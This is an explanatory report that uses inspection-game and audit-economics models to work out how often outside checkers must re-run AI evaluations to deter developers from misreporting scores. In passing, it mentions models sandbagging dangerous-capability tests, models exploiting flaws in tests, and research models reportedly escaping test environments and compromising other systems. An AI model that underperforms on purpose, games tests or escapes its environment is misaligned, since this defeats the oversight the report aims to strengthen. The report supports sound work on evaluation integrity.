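# How often AI evaluations must be re-run to deter misreporting: inspection-game and audit models

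## Why AI test results may be misreported and what a random re-run checks

Companies that build AI models also test them, and outsiders learn most of the results from the companies' own reports. A company can sometimes gain by misreporting its results. One remedy is to have an outside body repeat a random share of the tests and penalise any company whose report proves false. How large that share must be is a problem in inspection theory, a branch of game theory that developed around arms-control treaties and is closely related to the economics of tax audits. The answer depends on how much a company gains from a false report, how reliably a repeated test exposes it, and what the company loses if exposed. In this report, the company is the *developer*, the outside body is the *checker*, and a *re-run* is a repeat of a reported test on the same model under the reported conditions.

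### Evaluations and who relies on them

An AI evaluation is a test of a model that produces a result, usually a score. The most familiar kind is the benchmark. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) adopts a widely cited definition of a benchmark as a dataset, such as a few hundred exam questions with known answers, plus a metric that turns the model's responses into a number. In other evaluations, experts try to break through a model's safeguards, or the model works for hours inside a simulated computer network.

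An AI test score depends on how the test is run as well as on the model. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) calls the prompts, tools, memory and retry rules around a model the "harness", and gives examples of how much such choices change a result. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested hacking ability, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%. METR, an independent evaluator, first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after reviewers excluded successes that came from exploiting flaws in the tests. Nobody lied in either case, but a developer that wants a different score has many such choices it could change.

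Developers run most of these tests themselves. METR and a few similar organisations test some models before release, usually under private contracts, and Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that the developer can heavily influence the timing, scope and publication of this work. Customers use the results to choose a model, investors and insurers use them to judge a company, and journalists use them to describe the state of the field. The EU's AI Act requires tests of accuracy and robustness for high-risk systems. Stanford HAI, a university institute, warns policymakers that decisions on regulation, funding and deployment already rest on questionable readings of benchmark results. Developers also use the results to apply their own safety policies, which typically set capability thresholds and require extra safeguards before the developer goes ahead with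 a model that crosses one.

Few of these people can check what they read. Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* examined 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers and found that an outsider could validate only 21% of them from the information released with them. Holz's *Who checks what AI can do?* points out that tests on unreleased models are even harder to check. When OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed in 2026 that research models had escaped their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems, nobody outside those companies could have discovered or verified the events.

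### Inflation and deflation

Misreporting means knowingly reporting a result that differs from the one obtained. Honest mistakes and favorable but disclosed choices of harness don't count. A developer can report a result that is too high (*inflation*) or too low (*deflation*), and which of these benefits the developer depends on the test.

A developer can benefit from inflating any score that makes its model look good. Branford and Kraft describe how the model at the top of a benchmark table attracts downloads, citations and public trust. Developers can also benefit from inflating safety scores, such as the refusal rate, which is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. A developer that measured 93% and reports 99% looks more careful than it is and avoids the work of raising the rate to 99%.

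On dangerous-capability tests, developers have an incentive to get a low score instead of a high one. These tests ask whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, break into computer networks, or carry out AI research on its own. A high score means the developer has to build safeguards and launch later, and it may attract a regulator's attention. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) lists mandatory evaluations, reporting requirements and deployment restrictions among the obligations that a suppressed score could avoid. In that analysis, the model itself underperforms on purpose, which is usually called *sandbagging*. A developer can also arrange this, for instance by training the model to fail or by testing it with a deliberately weakened harness. A re-run may then reproduce the low score.

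Inflation faces more outside checks than deflation. Once a model is on sale, anyone can test it on public benchmark questions, and rivals have a strong incentive to do so. Deflation is harder to detect because the test materials are often hazardous and therefore confidential, and customers don't complain when a model is better at virology than reported. If only one of the two were to get an outside checker, the case for checking deflation looks stronger.

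### Two disputed scores

In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models. A version of one of them, Maverick, ranked second to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on LMArena, a site where users vote on chatbots' answers, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. This version was different from the one Meta had released to the public. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, LMArena said it was customised "to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made that clearer. The unmodified Maverick later ranked below rivals that were months old, as Neowin's *Llama 4 maverick* reported. Meta said in its defence that it had been trying out many versions, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. Heise also noted that Meta had labelled the entry "Experimental" and that LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customised models.

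Neither side disputes that the set-ups differed and that the difference was poorly disclosed. Critics also alleged that Meta had manipulated the model to score higher on benchmarks, which a Meta executive denied. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later came close to confirming the allegation. He told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun also said he had had almost nothing to do with the company's language models since the first Llama, so his account is probably second-hand.

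The other dispute concerns FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems written for the research institute Epoch AI. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored a little over 25%, while other companies' models scored less than 2% (Fortune, 2025). Epoch published its own results on 18 April 2025, and Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3*, noted that o3 did worse than OpenAI had stated. There are several innocent explanations. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, OpenAI may have used a stronger harness or more computing time, and the two organisations ran different subsets, one of 180 problems and the other of 290. The model had also changed. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI, quoted by Candid.Technology, said that the released o3 was optimised for cost and usefulness compared with the December version. Elliot Glazer, commenting on Epoch's own tests, said that OpenAI's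 announcement had given two scores, one of at most 10% and one of at least 25%, and that Epoch did not know what the higher one meant.

A separate complaint was about OpenAI's access to the FrontierMath benchmark. Epoch AI conceded in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the problems and could see the solutions, except for a planned holdout of 50. It also conceded that it had not been clear about this with the mathematicians who wrote the problems. Branford and Kraft note that OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. People became suspicious, but nobody has shown that OpenAI broke the promise.

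In both disputes, the reported score belonged to a different system from the one readers had in mind. No one proved that a developer had reported a score it never measured, and even LeCun's account describes swapped models without suggesting that scores were invented. Any re-run scheme therefore has to specify the model and the test conditions first.

### How a random re-run works

A full procedure would run as follows.

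1. The developer files its report. For every result it states the model version, harness, budget, number of attempts and scoring rule. It also files a hash of the model, a short fingerprint computed from the model's files that changes if anyone alters them.
2. The checker draws some of the results by lottery. The draw comes after the filing, because a developer that knew the outcome in advance would be honest about those results and free with the rest.
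3. The checker confirms that the model matches its hash and repeats the drawn tests under the reported conditions.
4. The checker compares old and new scores. Models choose their words partly at random, so the two will seldom agree exactly, and the checker needs a tolerance fixed beforehand.
5. A score within the tolerance stands. A larger gap opens an inquiry, and if the inquiry finds the report false, the developer pays a penalty.

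No AI regulator or industry scheme has adopted all five steps, but proposals cover most of them. The closest proposal is in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026), which sorts research claims into four tiers by what depends on them. The upper two tiers cover claims that a method reduces catastrophic risk and claims used to justify deployment or a governance decision. A third party would independently reproduce or adversarially check a fixed fraction of these claims, chosen by lottery. Navaie adds random spot-audits of published files, which would be hashed so that authors could not change them unnoticed. He observes that the expected loss from fabrication rises with the probability of selection, which is the central idea of the inspection models, but he does not specify the fraction or a schedule of penalties. The scheme also relies on journals and funders,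 which have little influence over a company's launch announcement, so Navaie looks to regulators and procurement rules to cover such cases. Current practice is far from this. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, which Navaie coded alone, none cited an independent replication, audit or outside red-team study of its main claim.

*Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) proposes a platform where reviewers see small random portions of a live test, compare them with a hash filed earlier, and redo the scoring. A significant mismatch leads to an investigation and possible punishment, and participants ideally put up collateral before they join. Because the reviewers re-score logged answers instead of running the model again, their check covers less than a re-run would.

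The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, has described a similar check without the lottery. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) sorts outside assessment by purpose: confirming the developer's work, testing its robustness with different methods, or supplying expertise the developer lacks. Confirmation includes "replication testing", which is essentially a re-run. An assessor with enough resources might repeat a whole suite of tests, but more commonly picks results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. This puts effort where an error would matter most, but it is predictable, so a developer may escape a second look by deflating a score to far below the threshold instead of just under it. Choosing results by lottery removes that advantage. The Forum notes that replication takes time and computing power, that the assessor may need a near-identical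 model and the exact prompts, and that some of the necessary information is commercially sensitive.

Developers have not committed to accepting such checks either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework 25% on third-party replication because OpenAI made no explicit commitment to have evaluations replicated and agreed to work with outside evaluators only where it judged deeper testing necessary.

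Brundage and colleagues want a broader institution, "frontier AI auditing", in which third parties with deep access to non-public information rigorously verify developers' safety and security claims, so that companies stop "checking their own homework". They grade audits by four AI Assurance Levels. Level 1 matches the best of current practice, and level 2, their near-term goal for the most advanced developers, relies less on the company's statements. Only at level 4 could an auditor rule out material deception, and levels 3 and 4 are not yet technically feasible. The levels measure the depth of an audit, not how many of a developer's results the auditor should repeat. The two interact, because an auditor with poor access will miss false reports however many results it examines.

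### The problem as a game

Game theory describes situations in which each party's best choice depends on what the other does. The parties are *players*, and a *payoff* is a number for how much a player values an outcome. Suppose a developer decides whether to report a test result honestly or inflate it, and a checker decides whether to re-run the test. A re-run always exposes a false report and lowers the checker's payoff by 1. An undetected false report gives the developer 4 and does harm that lowers the checker's payoff by 5. A developer who is caught gets none of the 4 and loses 6. Each cell below lists the developer's payoff first.

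| | Checker re-runs | Checker does not re-run |
|---|---|---|
| Developer reports honestly | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Developer inflates | −6, −1 | 4, −5 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the developer reports honestly, the checker would rather save the cost of the re-run. If the checker never re-runs, the developer would rather inflate its results. Inflation makes the re-run worth its cost again, and re-runs push the developer back to honesty, which restarts the cycle. A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own. The only one in this game uses *mixed strategies*, which are rules for choosing among actions at random with fixed probabilities.

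The *expected value* of inflating a result is the sum of each possible payoff times its probability. If the checker re-runs a quarter of reports, inflating is worth 0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 6 = 1.5 to the developer, which beats the 0 from honesty. If the checker re-runs half, inflating is worth −1. The developer is indifferent when the checker re-runs 40%. The checker is indifferent when the loss of 1 from re-running equals the expected harm from not re-running, which is 5 times the probability of inflation. That probability must therefore be 0.2. In equilibrium, the checker re-runs 40% of reports and 20% of reports are false. Some cheating remains because the checker decides afresh each time and hasn't bound itself to a re-run rate.

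Real re-runs are less reliable than this one, and a general treatment needs five quantities:

- *q*, the re-run rate: the probability that a given reported result gets a re-run;
- *d*, the detection power: the probability that a re-run exposes a report that is false;
- *a*, the false-alarm rate: the probability that a re-run wrongly flags an honest report;
- *G*, the gain: what the developer earns from a false report that never comes to light;
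- *F*, the penalty: what the developer loses on exposure, beyond the forfeited gain, in fines, damages and lost business.

The example had *d* = 1, *a* = 0, *G* = 4 and *F* = 6. The *deterrence condition* is the inequality in *q*, *d*, *G* and *F* that holds when the payoff from honesty is at least as high as the payoff from misreporting.

### Existing work on evaluation re-runs

As of December 2026, no published model appears to use realistic values for these five quantities in AI evaluations. Several recent papers study problems that partly overlap with this one.

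*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) has the most similar algebra, but its reporters are AI agents submitting proposals for approval. It uses audit intensity, gain and loss to state when misreporting stops being worthwhile, and it includes the cost of composing a misleading report, which the list above would subtract from *G*. *Optimal Regulation and Information Institutions with Hidden Network Equilibria* (2026) derives the minimum audit probability that keeps reports to a government truthful, with a margin in case the government has underestimated the gain from lying. For this result to hold, the government must commit to the audits in advance, because a regulator that expects only truthful reports has no reason to pay for checking them.

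Fewer sources give worked numbers. In an example about data protection, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an auditor who inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and has a 0.8 probability of spotting a deficiency in an inspected control. The chance of catching a given deficiency is then 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 in one audit and about 0.69 over three annual audits. Here 0.4 corresponds to *q* and 0.8 to *d*, but both values are illustrative. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) calculates that if a quarter of a company's AI-produced research would fail an audit, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. This calculation leaves out *G* and *F*, so it can't be used to judge whether the failures were worth the risk to whoever was responsible.

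Some papers treat the AI system itself as a strategic player. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) sets an evaluator against a possibly misaligned model, and *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) uses an inspection game between a problem-solving model and an auditing model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports a blinded exercise in detecting models built to underperform, which is relevant to *d* for deflated results. *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (2026) tests different audit schedules against a company that games its monitoring. The schedules include one audit at a fixed date, an audit every third round, and four audits at pseudo-random points in twelve rounds.

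*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) is the most general treatment of auditing, and derives optimal audit policies against agents who misreport for gain. It leaves noisy or partial verification as an open problem. AI evaluations usually face this problem, because a model's score can change between runs even when nobody has lied.

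## The re-run rate that makes misreporting unprofitable

Suppose the checker announces a re-run rate before the developer files its report, and the developer believes it. The developer's belief matters more than the true rate, because the developer decides what to report before any re-run takes place. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, model applicants who fake the information that a lender or a college uses to score them. In their model, an applicant who underestimates a concealed audit rate responds to that lower estimate. Audits that applicants don't expect can therefore catch faking without deterring it. Some misreporting also survives if the checker can't commit to the rate it announces.

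### The deterrence condition

An honest report earns the developer nothing extra, so its payoff is 0. A false report can end in two ways:

- With probability *qd*, the checker re-runs the result and exposes the report. The developer loses *F* but may keep part of what it gained. Call the share it keeps *k*, so its payoff is *kG* − *F*.
- With probability 1 − *qd*, nothing comes to light and the developer earns *G*.

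The share *k* depends on timing. If customers cancel their contracts as soon as the misreporting becomes public, *k* is close to 0. If the developer has already used the false score to close a funding round, *k* is close to 1.

The expected value of a false report is therefore:

(1 − *qd*)*G* + *qd*(*kG* − *F*) = *G* − *qd*[(1 − *k*)*G* + *F*]

The square bracket contains everything that exposure costs the developer, which is the forfeited part of the gain plus the penalty. Honesty pays at least as well as misreporting when the whole expression is zero or less:

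*qd*[(1 − *k*)*G* + *F*] ≥ *G*

Dividing by everything except *q* gives the deterrence condition:

*q* ≥ *G* / (*d*[(1 − *k*)*G* + *F*])

This derivation assumes that the developer is *risk-neutral*, meaning that it cares only about the average payoff, so a 10% chance of losing 10 is as bad as a certain loss of 1. It also assumes that re-runs never flag an honest report. False alarms make honesty less attractive and raise the required re-run rate.

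Suppose a false report is worth $10 million to the developer, and exposure brings a $40 million penalty and forfeits the whole gain (*G* = 10, *F* = 40, *k* = 0). Exposure then costs the developer $50 million, so the probability of exposure must be at least 10/50, or 0.2. If a re-run has a 50% chance of exposing a false report (*d* = 0.5), the checker must re-run 40% of results. If the chance is 90%, re-running about 22% is enough. At *d* = 0.2 the checker must re-run everything, and below that no rate suffices, because the false report would be profitable even if a re-run were certain. If the developer keeps its whole gain (*k* = 1), exposure costs it $40 million, and the required rate at *d* = 0.5 rises from 40% to 50%.

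The condition does not include the harm that a false report does to the public. A disastrous lie and a trivial one require the same re-run rate if they earn the developer the same amount and carry the same penalty. To deter a false claim about bioweapons risk, a checker therefore needs to know what the claim is worth to the developer. The size of the possible disaster matters when the checker decides how much deterrence is worth funding.

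### What can replace a re-run

The condition depends only on the product of the re-run rate and the detection power, so if one is halved, the other must double. A checker with a fixed budget can therefore compare them directly. In the example, raising the detection power *d* from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the number of re-runs per hundred results from 40 to 22. This saves money if the more powerful re-run costs less than 1.8 times as much.

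A larger penalty also reduces the required rate. The table below gives that rate for *G* = 10 and *k* = 0.

| Detection power | *F* = 10 | *F* = 40 | *F* = 90 | *F* = 490 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *d* = 0.1 | none suffices | none suffices | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| *d* = 0.2 | none suffices | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| *d* = 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| *d* = 0.9 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

More re-runs can make up for weaker detection only up to a point. Since *q* can't exceed 1, the detection power *d* must be at least *G* / [(1 − *k*)*G* + *F*]. A larger penalty lowers this minimum but never removes it. If a re-run reproduces the low score of a model trained to fail, *d* is 0 and no penalty deters misreporting. If *F* = 0, the developer risks only its gain, so it will misreport unless exposure is certain. If it keeps any of the gain after being caught, it will misreport even then.

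The checker can also reduce the incentive to misreport. In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model, an applicant chooses between faking a qualification and earning it by comparing their costs. In their example, acceptance is worth 1 to the applicant and being caught is worth −1, so being caught instead of accepted lowers the payoff by 2. Faking a statement of assets costs 0.2, and earning a real credential costs 0.6. If the lender detects 5% of fakes, the expected cost of faking is 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, so the applicant fakes. If it detects 40%, the expected cost is 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential. The applicant switches at a detection rate of 20%, where both options cost 0.6.

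Developers often have the same choice. Suppose that actually raising a refusal rate from 93% to 99% would cost 6. Misreporting then saves the developer only 6, even though the better score is worth 10, so the required re-run rate at *d* = 0.5 drops from 0.40 to 6/(0.5 × 50) = 0.24. In general, the numerator is the lower of *G* and the cost of the honest route. Anything that makes real improvement cheaper, such as shared safety methods, therefore reduces the number of re-runs the checker needs.

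The extra effort of composing a convincing falsehood is also subtracted from the gain. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* includes this effort in its version of the condition for AI agents. (The paper's final inequality gives the term the wrong sign, but its own payoff formulas imply a subtraction.) In the running example, extra effort valued at 2 would reduce the required rate from 0.40 to 0.32. But a developer that invents a score without running the test saves the price of the test, and if that price is 2, the required rate rises from 0.40 to 0.48.

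The paper also reports a simulation in which one language model proposed trades and another approved them, with audits on 30% of proposals. In the high-temptation setting, the first model gained 2 from an approved proposal and lost 1 if detected, so deterrence required a detection probability of about two thirds, and the audits could provide at most 0.3. But only 0.4% of the approved proposals broke the rules. Something other than the expected penalty must have kept violations low, perhaps the approving model's tendency to reject whatever it couldn't verify, so the result is weak evidence about the deterrence condition.

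A single re-run rate also won't deter every developer equally. If exposure would cost one developer 40 in penalties and lost business and another only 20, a re-run rate of 0.40 deters the first but not the second, which would need a rate of 0.67. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that an auditor choosing the best uniform rate for a mixed population deliberately tolerates cheating by those with the least to lose when deterring them too would cost more than it is worth.

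### Where the condition comes from

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, assumed that people commit an offence when they expect more from it than from using their time and money in some other way. The offender keeps the proceeds *Y* in any case and, if convicted, suffers a punishment equivalent to losing *f* in money. If *p* is the probability of conviction and *U* is the value the offender puts on an outcome, the expected value of the offence is *pU*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*U*(*Y*). For a risk-neutral offender, this gives the deterrence condition with *k* = 1, where *p* stands for *qd* and *f* for *F*.

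Becker used the formula to compare certainty with severity. Suppose the state raises *p* slightly and cuts *f* by the same percentage, which leaves the expected punishment unchanged. This makes no difference to a risk-neutral offender. It weakens deterrence for *risk-averse* offenders, who dislike gambles even when they are fair on average, and strengthens it for those who enjoy risk. Judges widely believed that certainty deters better than severity, but in Becker's model that is true only if criminals enjoy risk. Early estimates for seven felonies in the US also suggested that certainty deters better.

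Risk aversion modestly lowers the required re-run rate in the running example. If the developer has assets of 100 and its utility is the square root of its wealth, a common way to represent mild risk aversion, the required probability of exposure falls from 0.20 to 0.178. The re-run rate at *d* = 0.5 then falls from 0.40 to 0.36. It is unclear whether real developers are risk-averse or risk-seeking. A large company with diversified shareholders is probably close to risk-neutral. A start-up that will fail anyway without a good score has little to lose, so deterring it may require a higher rate than the formula gives.

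In 1972 the economists Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo applied Becker's approach to income tax and let the evader choose how much to hide. In their model, a taxpayer hides some income whenever the expected fine on the first hidden dollar is less than the tax it saves. If the tax rate is 30% and the fine is 60% of hidden income, charged in place of the tax, full honesty is best only when the audit rate is at least one half. Attitudes to risk don't affect this threshold, because so little is at stake on the first dollar, but they do affect how much the taxpayer hides when the audit rate is lower.

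A developer can also choose how much to misreport. In Allingham and Sandmo's model, an audit uncovers everything the taxpayer has hidden, but a re-run will usually expose a large inflation more easily than a small one. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that when detection depends on the size of a fake, applicants spread their faking over several items. Suppose that a developer can earn 10 by inflating one result by six points, with *d* = 0.9, or can inflate six results by one point each, earning a sixth of that amount on each, with *d* = 0.1. If every exposure carries the penalty of 40, deterring the single large inflation requires a re-run rate of 0.22 and deterring the small ones requires 0.40, so a checker that planned only for large inflations would leave the small ones profitable.

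In 1974, Shlomo Yitzhaki corrected Allingham and Sandmo's tax model, which based the fine on the income hidden, whereas many tax authorities base it on the tax evaded. With Yitzhaki's fine, a higher tax rate raises the gain from evasion and the fine in the same proportion, so it no longer makes evasion a better bet, but it still leaves taxpayers poorer. Piolatto and Rablen explain that if people become less willing to take a given risk as they become poorer, the model predicts that higher tax rates reduce evasion. Most empirical studies find the opposite, a conflict economists call the Yitzhaki puzzle.

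His correction is useful to a checker for another reason. Let the penalty be a multiple *m* of the gain, so that *F* = *mG*. The gain then cancels out of the deterrence condition:

*q* ≥ 1 / (*d*[1 − *k* + *m*])

With *m* = 4, *k* = 0 and *d* = 0.5, the required rate is 0.40, whether the false report is worth 10 or 1,000. This matters because *G* is probably the hardest of the five quantities to estimate in advance. Under a proportional penalty, the checker needs to estimate *G* only after exposing a false report, when it may be able to look at contracts and sales. But small inflations then carry small penalties. With *d* = 0.1 and *m* = 4, no re-run rate suffices, so a proportional scheme would also need a minimum fine.

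### Rare re-runs with very large penalties

Each re-run costs money, while threatening a larger penalty costs almost nothing unless someone has to impose it. Becker argued that if offenders are risk-neutral, the state can halve the probability of conviction and double the punishment, keeping the number of offences the same while spending less on police and courts. By the same argument, it could repeat this step until the probability is close to zero and the punishment is enormous. Becker thought this saving might explain why England in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries combined harsh punishments with a low chance of capture. In the running example, a penalty of 4,990 would reduce the required re-run rate from 0.40 to 0.004, or one result in 250.

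Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, prove that the best fine takes everything the offender has. If a fine were smaller than that, the state could raise it and spend less on detection, keeping the fine multiplied by the probability of detection constant. Offenders would behave as before and enforcement would cost less, so the smaller fine can't have been the best one.

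They add that the state should tolerate some offences even then. At full deterrence, the last person deterred would have gained about as much from the offence as others would have lost, so letting that person offend does society almost no net harm and saves enforcement costs. This argument counts the offender's gain as a benefit to society. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, first published in 1970, doubted that society puts any positive value on what a murderer or an arsonist gains. A developer gains from a false score largely at the expense of misled customers and honest rivals, so there is little reason to count that gain either. Polinsky and Shavell accept that excluding such gains would justify more deterrence, possibly complete deterrence.

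The most obvious omission in the simple argument for fining everyone their entire wealth is that wealth varies, and a developer can't pay more than it has. If a start-up has assets of 15, its penalty is at most 15 even if the law sets a higher one, and the required re-run rate at *d* = 0.5 is 0.80. With assets below 10, no rate is high enough. *A Note on Optimal Fines When Wealth Varies Among Individuals* (1991) finds that when wealth varies, the best fine is generally lower than the wealth of the richest offenders, and may be lower than the wealth of most. The state has to detect offences often enough to deter poorer people, and at that rate, a fine smaller than their entire wealth is enough to deter the rich.

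Polinsky and Shavell would use prison only after the fine has reached its maximum, because prison costs the public money and a fine merely transfers it. For an AI company, the nearest equivalents to prison are a ban on selling the model and personal liability for the executive who signed the report. Either could deter a company that has no money to pay a fine.

Risk aversion is another reason to avoid extreme fines, though a weaker one for misreporting than for most offences. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, some risk-averse people offend despite large fines, and the burden of bearing that risk can outweigh the savings on detection. This problem does not arise when the law punishes only those who fall below a standard and everyone meets it, because nobody then risks a fine. A ban on knowingly false reports is such a rule. An honest developer would be at risk only from the checker's mistakes,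 which are a serious concern when scores vary from run to run.

Stigler objected that equal penalties for small and large offences remove the incentive to choose the small one. Economists call this incentive *marginal deterrence*. If a thief loses a hand for taking $5, Stigler wrote, he may as well take $5,000. If a small inflation is worth 2 and a large one 10, and both carry a penalty of 40 and a 0.2 probability of exposure, the small one has an expected value of −6.4 and the large one 0. A developer that is going to misreport anyway, perhaps because its board is desperate, therefore does better with the large inflation.

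The checker can respond by scaling penalties to the offence. Fines of four times the gain would make both inflations worth exactly 0, and fines that rise faster than the gain would make the small one the better choice. But if the checker reserves the largest penalty for the worst falsehoods, it can combine a tiny *q* with a huge *F* only for those. Lesser falsehoods carry smaller penalties, so they need more re-runs than Becker's argument suggests.

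The argument also treats detection power and penalty as independent, and they may not be. Becker himself mentioned that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very severe. Andreoni (1991) modelled this in *Reasonable Doubt and the Optimal Magnitude of Fines*. When conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, the probability of conviction falls as the penalty rises, and applying the maximum penalty to every offence may even encourage crime. Andreoni concludes, like Stigler, that fines should rise with the severity of the offence.

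In the running example, suppose that the checker raises the penalty from 40 to 490 and the inquiry panel responds by demanding much stronger proof. A developer who is exposed now loses ten times as much. But if the stricter standard reduces *d* from 0.5 to 0.05, the required re-run rate is still 0.40. If *d* falls further, the larger penalty deters less than the smaller one did. We don't know whether a panel would become that cautious, but it would have plenty of grounds for doubt in AI evaluations, because a developer can nearly always blame a discrepancy on the harness or on chance.

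Offenders also adjust to the penalty. *Catch Laffer If You Can* (Distefano and Reito, 2025) models a game in which a taxpayer puts effort into hiding income and the government puts effort into finding it. Higher fines give the taxpayer more reason to conceal income, so concealment rises and the government succeeds less often. In this model the two effects cancel, and the fine makes no difference to tax revenue. The exact cancellation is specific to the model, but the mechanism is a worry for dangerous-capability tests. A developer who faces ruin if exposed has good reason to spend heavily on making a model fail convincingly, and that spending lowers *d* where it is probably already low.

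The choice between severity and detection also depends on whether the auditor takes the harm of false accusations into account. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti compare a private firm, which considers the cost of audits but not the harm to people it wrongly accuses, with a planner who considers both. The firm chooses the largest penalty allowed and as little detection as possible, while the planner audits more and punishes less. In their worked case, where the harm of a false accusation grows with the square of the penalty, the planner's best penalty doesn't depend on how profitable faking is, so the planner responds to more profitable faking only by increasing detection.

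## When the checker cannot commit to a re-run rate

The deterrence condition works only if developers believe the announced re-run rate, and they may have good reason not to. Suppose the checker announces a rate of 40% and every developer reports honestly in response. Each re-run would then cost money and expose nothing, so once the reports are in, the checker would do better to skip the re-runs and spend the money elsewhere. A developer that foresees this will ignore the announcement, and misreporting becomes worthwhile again. Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde (1986), in *The Tax Compliance Game*, describe a tax agency's announced audit policy as an "empty threat" for the same reason.

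### The game without commitment

A re-run costs the checker *c*, and exposing a false report is worth *B* to it. That value comes from preventing harm, so the checker loses *B* when a false report stays hidden. Adding *c* = 1 and *B* = 20 to the running example (*G* = 10, *F* = 40, *d* = 0.5, *k* = 0) gives the following average payoffs, with the developer's first.

| | Checker re-runs | Checker does not re-run |
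|---|---|---|
| Developer reports honestly | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Developer misreports | −15, −11 | 10, −20 |

A developer that misreports and faces a re-run gains 10 half the time and loses 40 half the time, for an average of −15. The checker loses 1 by doing that re-run and still suffers the harm of 20 half the time, for an average of −11.

As in the simpler game with perfect re-runs, one side always wants to switch, so no equilibrium exists in *pure strategies* (fixed choices). Von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, proves that the same is true at each stage of a longer inspection game.

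In the mixed equilibrium, each player's probability must leave the other indifferent, because a player who strictly preferred one action would simply take it. Let *m* be the probability that the developer misreports. A re-run exposes a false report with probability *md*, so it is worth *mdB* to the checker on average, and it costs *c*. The two are equal when

*m* = *c* / (*dB*)

which is 1/(0.5 × 20) = 0.1 in the example. The developer is indifferent when the re-run rate only just meets the deterrence condition. So the checker re-runs 40% of reports, and one in ten is false. No developer has to roll dice for this to happen. If some developers gain more from a false report than others, the tenth with the most to gain may misreport every time while the rest stay honest.

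This solution holds only when *m* and the required re-run rate are both below 1. If *d* is less than 0.05, a re-run isn't worth doing even when every report is false, so the checker never re-runs anything and developers always misreport. If *d* is between 0.05 and 0.2, re-runs are worth doing but can't deter anyone, so the checker re-runs everything and developers still misreport.

### Why a larger penalty may not reduce misreporting

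The formula for *m* does not include the penalty *F* or the developer's gain. The table below changes one quantity at a time.

| Change to the example | Re-run rate | Share of reports that are false |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Penalty rises from 40 to 90 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Gain rises from 10 to 20 | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| Cost of a re-run rises from 1 to 2 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Value of exposure rises from 20 to 40 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
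| Detection power rises from 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.06 |

Tsebelis (1990) drew this conclusion about crime in general. In a game between criminals and the police, a heavier penalty does not change how often people offend at equilibrium, under a wide range of conditions. This contradicts Becker's analysis, in which the state sets the probability of conviction, whereas in Tsebelis's game the police respond to what criminals do.

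When the penalty rises, developers at first misreport less. Re-runs then expose fewer false reports, so the checker cuts back on them until misreporting is as attractive as it was before. Out of 1,000 reports, 100 are false whether the penalty is 40 or 90, but the checker exposes 20 of them at the lower penalty and only 10 at the higher one. At the higher penalty, it saves 200 by doing 200 fewer re-runs but loses 200 because ten more false reports, each worth 20, stay hidden, so it is no better off.

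In *Penalty and Crime* (Tsebelis, 1993), the penalty changes the behaviour of the police but not the amount of crime. This result holds in two extensions of the model, one in which each side is uncertain about the other and one in which the players have more than two options, but it fails in several other situations.

A checker with a limited budget may be unable to re-run results as often as the equilibrium requires. If it can re-run only 30% of results and the penalty is 40, every developer misreports, because deterring misreporting requires re-running 40%. Raising the penalty to 90 lowers the required rate to 20%, which is within the checker's budget, and the share of false reports falls from 100% to 10%. The drop is so large partly because the developer has only two choices. Graetz and colleagues find the same sharp drop in a tax model with two income levels, but report a milder decline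 when taxpayers can choose how much to hide.

The result also depends on the offence being all-or-nothing. In *Commitment versus Flexibility in Enforcement Games*, Leshem and Tabbach (2012) let the offender choose how serious the offence will be and the enforcer choose how hard to investigate, with each increase in investigation costing more than the last. A larger sanction always reduces the seriousness of the offence in their model. Developers can choose how far to inflate a score, so this model may describe them better than one that offers only honesty or a lie of fixed size.

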